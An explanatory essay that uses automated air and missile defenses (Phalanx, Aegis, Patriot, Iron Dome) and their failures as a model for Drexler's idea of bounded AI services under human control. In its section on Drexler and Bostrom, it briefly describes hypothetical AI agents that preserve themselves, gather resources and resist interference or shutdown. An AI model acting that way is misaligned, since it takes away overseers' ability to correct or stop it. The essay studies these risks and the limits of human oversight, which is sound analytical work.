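# Automated air and missile defenses as a model for bounded defensive AI

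## Automated air defenses and the idea of a bounded defensive AI

Automated air and missile defenses are weapons that find incoming aircraft, missiles or rockets by radar, pick out the threats, and shoot at them with little or no human action in the moment. Navies and armies have used them since about 1980, mainly because an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond. People still decide in advance where the system stands, when it is on, what it may shoot at and whether it needs someone's approval before it fires.

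These weapons bear on the AI safety question of whether people can trust a machine to use force, or some other strong power, faster than they can follow, if its task is narrow enough. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers the hopeful answer that very capable AI could come as a set of limited services, including defense, with no single AI pursuing open-ended goals. Air defense is far cruder than anything Drexler has in mind, but it has a record of more than forty years, including failures such as US Patriot batteries shooting down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

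### Four systems

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun used as a point defense, meaning that it protects a single ship rather than a wide area. It fires at anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defenses, and the current version also engages small fast boats, helicopters and drones. The US Navy's official fact file, *MK 15* (2021), dates the first installation to 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea. Seaforces Online's unofficial reference page, *MK-15 CIWS*, gives an effective range of 3,600 meters. A missile flying near the speed of sound covers that distance in about eleven seconds, which helps explain why Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) describes the weapon's purpose as responding automatically, faster than a human can react.

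Aegis is a much larger combat system that connects a warship's radars, computers and weapons. US cruisers and destroyers carry it to protect themselves and the aircraft carriers and amphibious ships they escort. It defends against aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, surface ships and submarines. Its range depends on the missile. The longer-range types can hit aircraft well over a hundred kilometers away, and the interceptors for ballistic missiles can hit their targets above the atmosphere. Aegis first went to sea in 1983 aboard USS Ticonderoga (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). Many Aegis ships also carry Phalanx as their last layer of defense.

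Patriot, the US Army's land-based counterpart, uses a radar, a control station and a group of launchers to defend bases, cities and troops. The Army fielded it in January 1984 to defend against aircraft, and upgrades from 1988 onward added a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Some of its missiles can reach aircraft more than a hundred kilometers away, but its range against ballistic missiles is a few tens of kilometers. Much of the public understanding of how Patriot crews and software work together comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a largely personal account by an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s.

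Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, defends towns and other sites against rockets and artillery shells launched from roughly 4 to 70 kilometers away. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the battery normally doesn't fire at those heading for open ground.

### From detection to assessment

All four systems follow much the same steps, which the US Navy calls the "detect-to-engage" process. First, a radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. Many echoes come from waves, weather, birds or the ground, and software has to filter them out. Small, cheap drones make the filtering harder, and Watermolen reports that the Navy now uses machine learning for part of it.

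A computer then links successive echoes into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. On an Aegis ship, a component called Command and Decision merges data from several sensors into a single track file. The linking can go wrong, for example when interference between radars produces a false track, one with no real object behind it.

The system then classifies the track, judging what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and relying heavily on its speed, height and path. The crew has to determine separately whose object it is, with help from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, since its transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong code. In Hawley's breakdown of the Patriot sequence, the radar detects and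 classifies, and people are supposed to add the outside information and context that the radar lacks.

A decision to fire must satisfy both the rules of engagement and the engagement envelope. Rules of engagement are orders specifying when a unit may use force, including in self-defense. The engagement envelope is the set of conditions (target type, position, speed, time, mode) under which the system itself may fire. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement and fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires when its criteria are met unless an operator stops it. The operator then has supervisory control, also called being "on the loop", which means watching an automated process and stepping in when needed.

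After a human or automated decision to fire, computers calculate when to launch and where the interceptor should meet the target. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, but no one can stop 20-millimeter rounds after they are fired.

The last step is kill assessment, which determines whether the target is destroyed or needs another shot. According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, Phalanx automatically performs functions that separate systems usually handle, including search, tracking, threat evaluation, kill assessment and cease-fire. In Watermolen's description of the usual Aegis sequence, the crew does more. Operators select the weapon, and the computers calculate timing and intercept points.

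Each step relies on the earlier results being correct, wherever human operators are involved in the process. If a friendly jet is misclassified as hostile, the system will calculate the intercept just as accurately as it would for an enemy jet.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, largely in response to a scenario in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In that scenario, a single AI system improves its own design until it far surpasses people, then acts on the world to achieve some goal. Almost any goal would cause trouble, because an agent with an open-ended aim has reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist interference, all of which are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom called these intermediate aims convergent instrumental goals.

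Drexler accepts the reasoning for agents of that kind but denies that high capability requires such agents. His alternative is comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, with what he calls "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Translation is his favorite example. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job ends once it has turned one text into another. Seizing more computers or preventing its own shutdown would not improve the system's score on that job. Training for efficiency also pushes it to use fewer resources.

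The argument depends heavily on two further claims. The first is that developing a system is separate from using it, so developers can train a product with vast resources, test it at length and then deploy it in a stable form that does not rewrite itself. The second is that the services can include building new services. If so, the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could do (hence "comprehensive"), and people would gain little from building the agent.

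Drexler's report mentions air defense only briefly. He cites launching defensive missiles and controlling vehicles as tasks where computers respond faster than people, and he expects competition to push such "tactical" decisions toward machines. He argues that strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher and there is more time. A system able to make excellent strategic choices could equally well offer a person excellent options. Under this division, a commander decides whether and how to defend a place, and the machine makes the decisions needed in the seconds while a missile is approaching.

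Drexler's report then turns to a much more ambitious idea. He imagines AI-based security services strong enough to keep the world safe even from superintelligent agents that do not share human values. Designers would first run contests between simulated attackers and defenders, with the simulations biased in the attackers' favor. They would then deploy defenses with large margins before any dangerous agent exists, watch for threatening physical capabilities, and act to block them. Drexler admits that this is an abstract sketch. He also notes that, as with missile defense, nominally defensive systems often have offensive uses, and rivals arm themselves in response.

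Drexler's later writing keeps the idea and adds structure. In a forum exchange with a critic, he recommended using systems with focused capabilities for engineering design, strategic planning and attack-and-defense exercises, so that "defense has first move" and can gather its resources before an adversary appears. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to a large institution. Competing AI models draft plans, and people choose among them with AI advice. Specialized systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan with defined authority and budgets, while other systems monitor the results. He hopes that rapidly deploying "verifiably defensive systems" would make attack pointless.

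A gun that covers 3,600 meters around one ship is decent evidence that a machine can do a fast, narrow job within set limits. It is much weaker evidence about a service that has to judge which physical capabilities anywhere in the world pose a threat.

### Doubts about the services model

Several readers who took the proposal seriously doubted that services would stay narrow. Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

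Ngo's reasons are mostly about efficiency. Many complex tasks do not split cleanly into parts, and systems that learn their own internal organization already tend to outperform those whose parts people have specified. If many services need the same mental faculties, it will be more efficient to build one system that has them all. The services also need a coordinator, and one with a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans starts to resemble the agent that the model was meant to avoid. People will also be under pressure to give up control. A chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice serves no purpose, and the firm may end up giving the AI an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agrees that this last outcome is dangerous and thinks it more relevant than other threats.

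In a separate forum comment, Drexler quotes a critic, named only as Nate, who made the same point more bluntly. Nate argued that either the separate services lack the core of intelligence and do not matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler answered that his argument never assumed limited intelligence. He argues that collusion among highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to set up.

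Developments in AI since 2019 have sharpened the disagreement. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers now adapt to many tasks. Its author had understood the report to describe a separate model trained from scratch for each job, though this was perhaps not what Drexler intended. Drexler's own update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, argues that the services view still fits large language models because what matters is how people combine systems and what roles they give them. He can cite the report's translation example, which already combined broad knowledge with a narrow task.

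But the change matters a good deal for the comparison with air defense. Phalanx can do little beyond finding and shooting at things near a ship, so nobody has to restrict it to that job. A defensive service built on a general model could do many other things, so people would have to keep it narrow by limiting the inputs, permissions and resources they give it.

Military use may also be a bad place to start. A contributor to *Drexler on AI Risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls it an especially risky case for the services model because military goals are harder to specify than financial ones and rivals have a strong incentive to outpace each other.

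### The limits in question

Whether the hope is reasonable depends on what the bounds are and how well they hold. Air defenses have five: permitted targets, space, time, ammunition and human authority.

Permitted targets are the kinds of object a system may engage, such as ballistic missiles but not aircraft. This limit depends on how accurately the system classifies the objects it tracks. The limit on space includes both the weapon's physical reach and any smaller zone the crew sets. The limit on time covers how long the system stays in a mode that lets it fire and how long each engagement lasts. Rough equivalents for an AI service could be a list of allowed actions, a restricted set of networks or machines, and a permission that expires.

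Ammunition is the simplest of the five limits. A Phalanx magazine holds 1,550 rounds, and at the top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute the gun empties it in about twenty seconds. The gun then cannot fire until sailors reload it, even if the software malfunctions. Drexler's "bounded resources" would similarly limit an AI service by capping its computing power, money or equipment. Unlike an empty magazine, such a cap depends on controls to enforce it.

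Human authority, the power to approve an engagement, stop it, change the settings or turn the system off, is the hardest of the five to define. Hawley noted in 2017 that US air and missile defenses had operated for roughly twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials would declare the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

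## How an engagement envelope is specified

Hawley complained that nobody had defined human control, but an engagement envelope has to be defined precisely because a computer must apply it. Engineers and crews write it as conditions on things a radar can measure, mainly position, heading, height and speed, and the software checks every track against them. Some conditions are part of the design, and others are numbers that a crew types in before the fighting starts.

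### Phalanx's threat logic

Phalanx has the simplest envelope of the four systems. According to the naval reference site NavWeaps, its search radar picks up a contact at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometers). The software then starts a track and puts it through three tests.

The system checks whether the contact is closing and discards anything moving away from the ship. This is easy to test because the search antenna turns 90 times a minute, so a missile flying straight in at 300 meters a second is 200 meters nearer with each turn.

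The system then works out whether the contact could hit the ship, given its heading and speed. Some anti-ship missiles turn hard or dive on the final run, so the test can't just extend the present path in a straight line. It must also include contacts that are not yet pointed at the ship but could still turn toward it.

The last criterion is speed. The gun engages only targets between a set minimum and maximum speed, and the operator can change both limits by hand. This makes speed the most adjustable part of the logic, and also the easiest to get wrong. A minimum set too low makes a passing helicopter qualify as a threat, while one set too high excludes a slow drone.

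None of the three tests checks whether a target is friendly. Phalanx does not read IFF replies, so a friendly jet flying toward the ship at a speed between the limits passes all three. People have to compensate by choosing when to put the gun in automatic mode and by keeping friendly aircraft out of its range.

When a contact meets the engagement criteria, the Phalanx software assigns it a priority. The tracking radar locks on at about 5 nautical miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles. During firing, the radar tracks both the target and the bullets, and the computer steers the bullets onto the target. The gun stops firing at the target when it disappears from the radar, or when it abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The gun then moves to the next threat or ceases fire. Phalanx meets the requirement for a bounded result in Drexler's definition of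 a service because a measurable condition ends each engagement.

The ship also needs protection from the gun. The mount can swing most of the way around, so software and mechanical stops keep it from firing into the ship's structure. The mechanical stops are the only part of the envelope that works even if the radar is wrong and the program has crashed.

### The time budget

The reason for leaving these tests to a machine is arithmetic. A radar cannot normally see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon, at a distance of roughly

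d = 4.12(√h1 + √h2)

where d is in kilometers and h1 and h2 are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. The formula comes from the geometry of a line that just touches a sphere. For an Earth with no atmosphere the constant would be 3.57. Air bends radio waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which raises the constant to 4.12.

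A radar 25 meters above the water can't detect a missile flying at 4 meters until it is about 29 kilometers away, because the Earth's curvature hides it. At 300 meters a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 96 seconds later. The same radar could in principle detect an aircraft at 10,000 meters from more than 430 kilometers away, which at airliner speed gives the crew nearly half an hour of warning. Crews are therefore short of time mainly against low, fast targets.

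The formula gives only a first estimate, so a crew that has calculated 96 seconds may have more or less time in practice. According to an article at CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, air and sea temperature, humidity, wind and waves strongly affect how radar energy travels. The article compares the distances at which the main Aegis radar began tracking targets in 20 live-fire exercises under different conditions.

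Phalanx starts later than the horizon would allow because its own radar does not pick up the missile until it is 10 nautical miles away. The table gives the seconds left before impact at each step NavWeaps describes, for a missile flying at 300 meters a second and a supersonic one flying at 900.

| Distance from ship | What Phalanx does | Seconds left at 300 m/s | Seconds left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
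| 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) | Starts a track | 62 | 21 |
| 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) | Sets priority, locks on | 31 | 10 |
| 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) | Opens fire | 12 | 4 |

A person checking the gun's target would have about 19 seconds between lock-on and opening fire against the slower missile, and 6 against the faster one. That might be enough time to press a button, but it is very little time to find out whose aircraft is on the screen.

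Not all of the last 12 seconds are useful. The bullets leave the barrel at 1,113 meters a second and slow down in flight, so the first ones take at least 2.6 seconds to reach the missile. Sources also disagree about the range at which the bullets do much damage. Seaforces Online gives an effective range of 3,600 meters. The NavWeaps data page on the gun lists that as the distance at which the gun engages, and puts the maximum effective range at only 1,490 meters. A newer round reaches farther, but the shorter range leaves the gun about five useful seconds.

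Larger ship systems face the same time pressure. The Navy training text *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* describes a system that links the radars and weapons of non-Aegis ships. According to the text, less than a minute passes between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it.

### Ammunition as a limit

At 75 rounds a second, a full Phalanx magazine lasts about 21 seconds, a tight limit given the time budget. A gun that fired continuously from when a missile was 2 nautical miles away until it arrived would use about 925 rounds, leaving about eight seconds of fire for the next target. Phalanx can process up to six threats at a time, and dividing the magazine equally among six would allow less than three and a half seconds of fire at each.

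Designers responded by changing the rule for ceasing fire. From the 1988 version on, the software matches the length of the burst to the type of target, which saves rounds for later targets. Designers also sped up reloading, which took two sailors 10 to 30 minutes on the first version and takes less than five with a preloaded cassette. But a missile at 300 meters a second covers 90 kilometers in five minutes, so a gun that runs out of rounds during a raid can't be reloaded in time to fire again in that raid.

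Patriot's stock of ready missiles is small too. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) gives a battalion a maximum of 192, with six batteries of up to eight launchers each and four missiles per launcher. A battery could therefore fire at most 32 missiles before reloading. A later Army manual, *Patriot Air Defense System*, describes the smaller PAC-3 interceptor, which fits sixteen to a launcher and raises a battery's maximum to 128.

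A weapon's magazine capacity puts the same limit on the harm it can do in a malfunction and the protection it can give in an attack, so raising the limit on protection also raises the limit on harm.

### Aegis doctrine statements

An Aegis ship watches a much larger volume of air and sea, which may also contain airliners, friendly jets and other warships. Three general tests would flag far too many objects, so the crew instead enters if-then rules called doctrine statements. The "if" part describes a kind of track, and the "then" part specifies what the combat system should do about it.

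The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals that come with Navy combat systems, describes the "manual insertion" of doctrine "to adjust and select automated system reactions". It requires the manuals to cover every factor in threat evaluation, including the track's position relative to the defended zone, its identification, and its course, speed and altitude. *Theater Air Defense Cornerstones* (Foard, 2000), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped develop naval air defenses, lists "automated doctrine execution" as a continuing part of such systems.

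Here is an invented statement, with invented numbers:

- IF the track's identity is unknown or hostile,
- AND it is within 30 kilometers of the ship,
- AND it lies between east-northeast and east-southeast,
- AND it is below 300 meters,
- AND it is closing at more than 200 meters a second,
- THEN alert the officer in charge and recommend a missile.

An airliner at 10,000 meters fails the altitude condition, and a helicopter fails the speed condition. A friendly jet with a working transponder fails the identity condition, but the same jet meets every condition if its transponder is dead and it comes home low and fast from the east. The sea-skimming missile from the earlier calculation first appears at 29 kilometers, already inside the 30-kilometer limit, so the rule applies to it as soon as the ship has a firm track, about a minute and a half before impact.

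Small edits matter a lot. If the officer widens the sector to the full circle, aircraft from a nearby airport may meet the criteria. If the officer changes "recommend" to "fire" in the last line, the ship may launch without anyone's approval.

The rule's main strength is that somebody wrote it in advance, with time to think about which direction an attack would come from and who else would be flying. Its weakness is that the writer had to predict what the ship would face. Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, told The War Zone in *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* that crews use planning software to divide the radar's effort between kinds of threat. They know where they are and what is likely to attack them, he said, and tune the system for "the most likely scenario that you're going to face that day". A doctrine statement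 relies on the same kind of prediction, and if something unlikely happens instead, the rule stays the same until a person changes it.

### Iron Dome's impact prediction

Unlike the naval systems, Iron Dome has a condition based on the predicted landing point. Each Iron Dome system has a radar, a computer and several launchers, according to The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel’s Iron Dome interceptor*.

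The prediction is possible because a simple rocket cannot steer. After its motor burns out, only gravity and air act on it. Leaving out the air, a rocket at height z that is climbing at speed v will reach the ground after

t = (v + √(v² + 2gz)) / g

seconds, where g is 9.81 meters per second squared. Its horizontal speed multiplied by t gives the distance still to go. Suppose the radar finds a rocket 3,000 meters up, climbing at 200 meters a second and moving forward at 250. It will land in 52 seconds, about 13 kilometers farther on. If the radar has misjudged the forward speed by one percent, the prediction is off by 130 meters. That is harmless over a desert and may decide the matter at the edge of a town. Somebody therefore has to choose how wide a margin to draw around each defended area, and a wider margin costs more interceptors. A rocket that could steer would break the rule altogether.

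Iron Dome can save many interceptors by letting rockets fall when they don't threaten populated areas. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* estimates that 24 percent of the rockets arriving over Israel threatened populated areas in 2014, 36 percent in 2021, and about 40 percent in a later round of fighting with Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In that later round, about 17 percent of the rockets launched misfired or came down in Gaza, so roughly 33 of every 100 launched endangered a populated area. At the 97 percent interception rate that the article says is claimed for Iron Dome, one of those 33 would have got through.

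Interception rates of that order have been disputed since Iron Dome's first large test, in November 2012. Israel announced a rate of 87 percent. *How Many Rockets Did Iron Dome Shoot Down?* (Shapir, 2013) reports that Theodore Postol of MIT, working with the Israeli researcher Mordechai Shefer and an unnamed engineer from the arms maker Raytheon, arrived at 5 percent. Talking Points Memo points out that a House subcommittee relied heavily on Postol's research when it rebuked the US military over its claims for Patriot in the early 1990s, and that his method for Iron Dome was very similar. Postol later repeated the finding using photographs, video and Israeli insurance claims. That analysis, summarized in The Forward's *MIT Expert Says Israel’s Much-Vaunted Iron Dome Only 5% Effective*, credits Israel's low casualties to shelters, early warning and the small size of the rockets.

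Some of the gap may be a matter of definition. Talking Points Memo describes Postol as counting rockets that Iron Dome "disarmed". An interceptor can break up a rocket but leave the warhead intact, and the warhead still lands. But definitions can't explain everything. An opinion article in the Jewish Journal objects that none of Postol's images show the targeted rocket, and that his result therefore rests on calculations of how Iron Dome ought to work. It adds that Richard Lloyd, another Iron Dome critic, estimated a success rate of 30 to 40 percent from the same footage.

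The National Interest article estimates that 14 percent of the rockets launched in 2014 failed and that 24 percent of those arriving threatened populated areas, or about 21 of every 100 launched. If Iron Dome had stopped only 5 percent of these 21, about 20 would have hit, but the article estimates that only 3.6 did. These estimates give a rough interception rate of 83 percent, somewhat below the 90 percent that officials were claiming at the time. A rate near 5 percent therefore looks very hard to defend for 2014, unless the counts of threats or hits are badly wrong.

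Iron Dome's official interception rate could be somewhat wrong. When the system destroys a rocket, the only evidence that the rocket threatened a town is the computer's prediction of where it would have landed. If the computer labels too many rockets as threats, the official rate rises without any extra protection. In *Iron Dome*, Armstrong draws on a study of rocket attacks and defenses to reach the more moderate conclusion that the system's value may have been largely symbolic in 2012 but that it was very influential by 2014. That seems the safest reading of the public evidence. Armstrong also notes that an enemy can counter the interceptors by firing larger salvos.

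Nearly all of this argument is about whether the interceptors work, but the same evidence suggests that the rule for choosing targets works fairly well. A rocket that the computer wrongly dismisses lands in a populated area and counts as a hit, just like one that an interceptor misses. The 3.6 percent hit rate includes both kinds of failure, so wrongly dismissed rockets cannot have been more than a few in every hundred. The public figures are much less useful for estimating the opposite error, which is firing interceptors at rockets that would have landed in a field.

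### Classification by flight profile

A Patriot battery has to deal with a wider range of objects than Iron Dome, and its crew has to enter a lot of data before it can start, a step the Army's 1987 manual calls initialization. At battalion headquarters, operators enter the defended assets, the weapons control areas and the criteria for identifying targets, which are common to every battery. Each battery adds its own location and the direction its radar faces. The radar antenna does not rotate in operation, so the battalion's operations officer chooses that direction based on where the greatest threat seems likely to come from.

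Errors in measuring or entering the alignment data affect every later step, and the manual calls for extreme care in both. A radar misaligned by one degree places an aircraft 100 kilometers away about 1.7 kilometers from its true position. Even if the software's rules are correct, it would then apply them to the wrong position.

The system sorts tracks largely by how they fly. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) describes the differences that make this possible. A tactical ballistic missile has rocket power only at the start of its flight and then follows a ballistic path, like a thrown stone. A cruise missile launches with a booster and then flies on an air-breathing engine like an airplane's, often at low or very low altitude.

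A ballistic missile is much easier to recognize than a cruise missile. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometers has to reach about 1,700 meters a second and will climb to about 75 kilometers. No aircraft that a battery is likely to meet flies that fast or that high. A cruise missile flies at speeds and heights similar to those of ordinary aircraft, and its path may look like that of a small jet.

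Anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions, pose a different problem because a jet descending to land at a base near the battery can briefly look much like one. Both can appear to the radar as a fast object coming down straight toward the antenna. In March 2003 a British Tornado met the criteria for classification as an anti-radiation missile, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) described those criteria as "very broad".

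After classifying an object, the battery must still determine whose it is. The 1987 manual lists six identities that a battery can give a track: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. Four of the six are degrees of friendliness, which suggests that the system could rarely be certain.

### Why every rule is a proxy

Hostility depends on who launched an object and what they intend, which a radar does not measure. A radar measures the object's position, its motion and the characteristics of its echo, and an IFF set adds whether a transponder replied. Every rule in this section uses some of these measurements as a proxy for hostility, and is only as reliable as the match between those measurements and actual hostility.

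A ballistic path is the most reliable sign of a threat. Hardly anything harmless comes down on a city from 75 kilometers up, so a battery that fires at every such track will seldom fire by mistake, provided the track is real. Iron Dome's rule also works well because it tests for the harm itself. A rocket about to land on a school needs to be stopped no matter who fired it or why. Phalanx's three tests are less reliable, because friendly aircraft have ordinary reasons to fly toward ships. A missing IFF reply is the least reliable sign of a threat.

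Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would spare more friendly jets, but they would also miss any missile that flew in a way the programmers had not expected. The right criteria depend on which weapons the enemy has and what other aircraft are nearby, and both can change faster than the software. A rule that works almost perfectly over an empty ocean can work badly near a busy airfield.

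Drexler's proposed defenses would also rely on proxies, since they are meant to watch for threatening physical capabilities. A laboratory or factory that could build a weapon usually has peaceful uses too, and it lacks a distinctive sign like a missile's ballistic arc.

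## Operating modes and who may authorize fire

Whether the system fires on a track that meets every condition in an engagement envelope depends on the system's mode and its crew's orders. If nobody touches the controls for the next thirty seconds, the weapon will shoot in some modes and hold its fire in others, which gives a simple way to compare them.

### The modes of the four systems

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a Navy training text, describes two main modes for Phalanx. In automatic mode, the program identifies a contact as a threat, fires at it and assesses whether it has been destroyed. In manual mode, the program searches for and evaluates contacts in the same way but stops at a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires the gun. An override lets the operator break off an automatic engagement. The gun also has a standby setting, in which it has power but will not engage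 anything.

Published accounts of Aegis describe more operating modes. In the manual setting, a person starts and carries out each engagement using the computers' calculations. In the semi-automatic setting, doctrine statements (the crew's if-then rules) automate part of the preparation, but a person must still act before the ship launches a missile. In the fully automatic setting, which crews call Auto-Special, the ship launches at any track that matches an active statement unless someone intervenes. A crew can therefore keep automatic fire quite narrow, for example by allowing it only against low, fast missiles from one direction and making every other decision itself.

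Aegis also has a key-operated fire-inhibit switch. The red position blocks all missile launches, regardless of the mode or doctrine in force, and the green position allows them. Because the switch interrupts firing in hardware, it protects against bad software, much as the mechanical stops on a Phalanx mount do. But it blocks necessary launches as well as mistaken ones, so a ship with the switch at red cannot defend itself with missiles.

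Patriot has two modes, semi-automatic and automatic. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from an earlier defense against nuclear missiles. Hawley objects that it is nearly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" where an operator can influence an engagement without shutting the process down. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with ballistic missiles, because engaging one is too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step.

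After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, commanders improvised a way to inhibit firing. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which gave them what Hawley calls a "second look". With the software still in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready could amount to an order to fire, and a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft that way.

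Less public information is available about Iron Dome. In most accounts, a soldier approves each launch within seconds, after the computer has predicted where the rocket will land, though some also mention an automatic setting.

| System and mode | What the machine does alone | What a person must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Searches, tracks, evaluates, recommends | Fire the gun | Holds |
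| Phalanx, automatic | Everything from search to kill assessment | Nothing, but can override | Fires |
| Aegis, manual | Tracks and calculates | Start and complete each engagement | Holds |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | Prepares engagements under doctrine statements | Take the firing action | Holds |
| Aegis, automatic | Launches at tracks that match active doctrine | Nothing, but can stop it | Fires, if the inhibit switch is at green |
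| Patriot, semi-automatic | Tracks, classifies, recommends | Approve the engagement | Holds |
| Patriot, automatic | Launches at tracks that meet its criteria | Nothing, but can stop it | Fires |
| Iron Dome, as usually described | Predicts impact, recommends | Approve the launch | Holds |

In most modes that hold fire until a person approves, the machine has already selected the target before the person has to decide. The person reviews its recommendation, often with only seconds to look for a reason to refuse. These modes do differ from those that fire by default, but by less than the phrase "a human decides" suggests.

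The default also matters less when the automatic action is harmless. The same training text covers the Ship Self-Defense System of non-Aegis ships, which in automatic mode can fire weapons, jam a missile's radar, or launch decoys such as chaff, a cloud of reflective strips. Launching a decoy at a false track only wastes the decoy, so crews can accept automatic decoy launches long before they accept automatic missile fire.

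### Orders from outside the console

Weapons control status is a standing order that sets how sure air defense units must be before they fire. US and NATO forces use three statuses. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

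Under tight, operators may fire only at targets shown to be hostile. The change to free lets them fire at any target not shown to be friendly. An aircraft with a dead transponder and no flight plan cannot be shown to be either, so it is safe under tight but a legitimate target under free. Commanders can set a different status for each kind of target, and they usually choose free for ballistic missiles because there is no friendly traffic to confuse them with.

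A control status is an order to people, and the weapon may be unable to apply it. Phalanx doesn't read IFF replies, so it can't apply weapons tight to a contact, and a captain under that order has to comply by choosing the gun's mode. Patriot's computer has some of the relevant data, because crews enter weapons control areas when they set up the battery, but how well it applies the status depends on how accurately it identifies the track.

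Rules of engagement take precedence over the control status and cover much more than air defense. Under the US standing rules, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever the control status. The commander can therefore fire in self-defense even under weapons hold, and self-defense is the usual legal basis for firing a ship's last-ditch gun. A missile in flight is clearly a hostile act, but intent can be hard to judge, because the crew of an aircraft flying toward a ship may be attacking, lost or curious.

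Engagement authority is the power to order a particular shot, and who holds it depends mostly on how much time there is to decide. In Hawley's diagram of a Patriot unit, the battalion, which coordinates several batteries, receives this authority from an Air Force controlling authority above it. That works for aircraft, which may be in view for many minutes. For ballistic missiles, commanders normally delegate the authority to the battalion or the battery, because the warhead would land before a request could go up the chain of command and an answer come back. On a warship, the captain holds the authority and can delegate it to the tactical action officer, who directs combat from the combat information center.

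Command arrangements also determine whether a battery holds or fires by default. Under what the Army calls centralized control, a battery needs permission from a higher headquarters for each engagement. Under decentralized control, it engages on its own while the headquarters watches and steps in to prevent mistakes. The US Navy runs much of its fleet defense by "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior objects. A battery in automatic mode under decentralized control thus has two layers of supervisors, each of which can stop an error only after noticing it.

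Supervisors who do notice can give two stop orders. "Cease fire" means that a unit launches nothing more at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is for emergencies and also requires the unit to destroy those missiles if it can.

### USS Stark and USS Gravely

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet in the Persian Gulf fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate Stark. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew had tracked the jet on radar and called it by radio, but the ship's Phalanx was on standby and the ship did not fire in its own defense.

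The Navy's investigation concluded that the rules of engagement allowed the captain to defend the ship without waiting for the first hit. The pilot launched the missiles from roughly 40 and 30 kilometers away. At 300 meters a second, the first would take about two minutes to arrive and the second a little over a minute and a half. But the crew did not recognize the attack until the last seconds, and a gun on standby relies on a person to recognize it.

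Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. Frigates of Stark's class carry their only Phalanx at the stern, and the missiles came from ahead and to the left, where the ship's own structure may have blocked the gun. The captain would probably have had to turn the ship as well. There were also reasons to use standby that evening, since the Gulf was full of neutral aircraft and ships, and Iraq was not an enemy of the United States.

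The destroyer USS Gravely survived a similar attack in the Red Sea on January 30, 2024. Yemen's Houthi movement fired an anti-ship cruise missile that came within about a mile of the ship before Phalanx reportedly shot it down. At 300 meters a second, a missile a mile away is between five and six seconds from impact. American ships had generally been stopping such missiles much farther out, so Gravely appears to have been relying on its last layer of defense. The early press reports relied on unnamed US officials and did not mention which mode the gun was in. The crew was probably not approving targets one by one at that range, but this is a guess.

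The two crews differed in how much they expected an attack, as well as in the mode they chose. Gravely's crew had spent weeks in waters where other ships were under attack, while Stark's was patrolling near a war between other countries. A crew that expects to be shot at sets its weapons accordingly. Choosing a mode, like writing a doctrine statement, therefore involves predicting the threat, and Stark's crew predicted it wrongly.

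A little arithmetic shows what the forecast has to weigh. Suppose that a track meeting the gun's criteria is a real missile with probability p, and that a person whose approval is needed would fail to give it in time with probability m. Let A be the number of people who die if the missile hits, and B the number who die if the gun shoots down a harmless aircraft. To keep things simple, assume that the gun never misses, that a person who must approve each shot never approves a bad one, and that nobody catches errors in automatic mode. Automatic mode then costs fewer lives on average when

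p × m × A > (1 − p) × B

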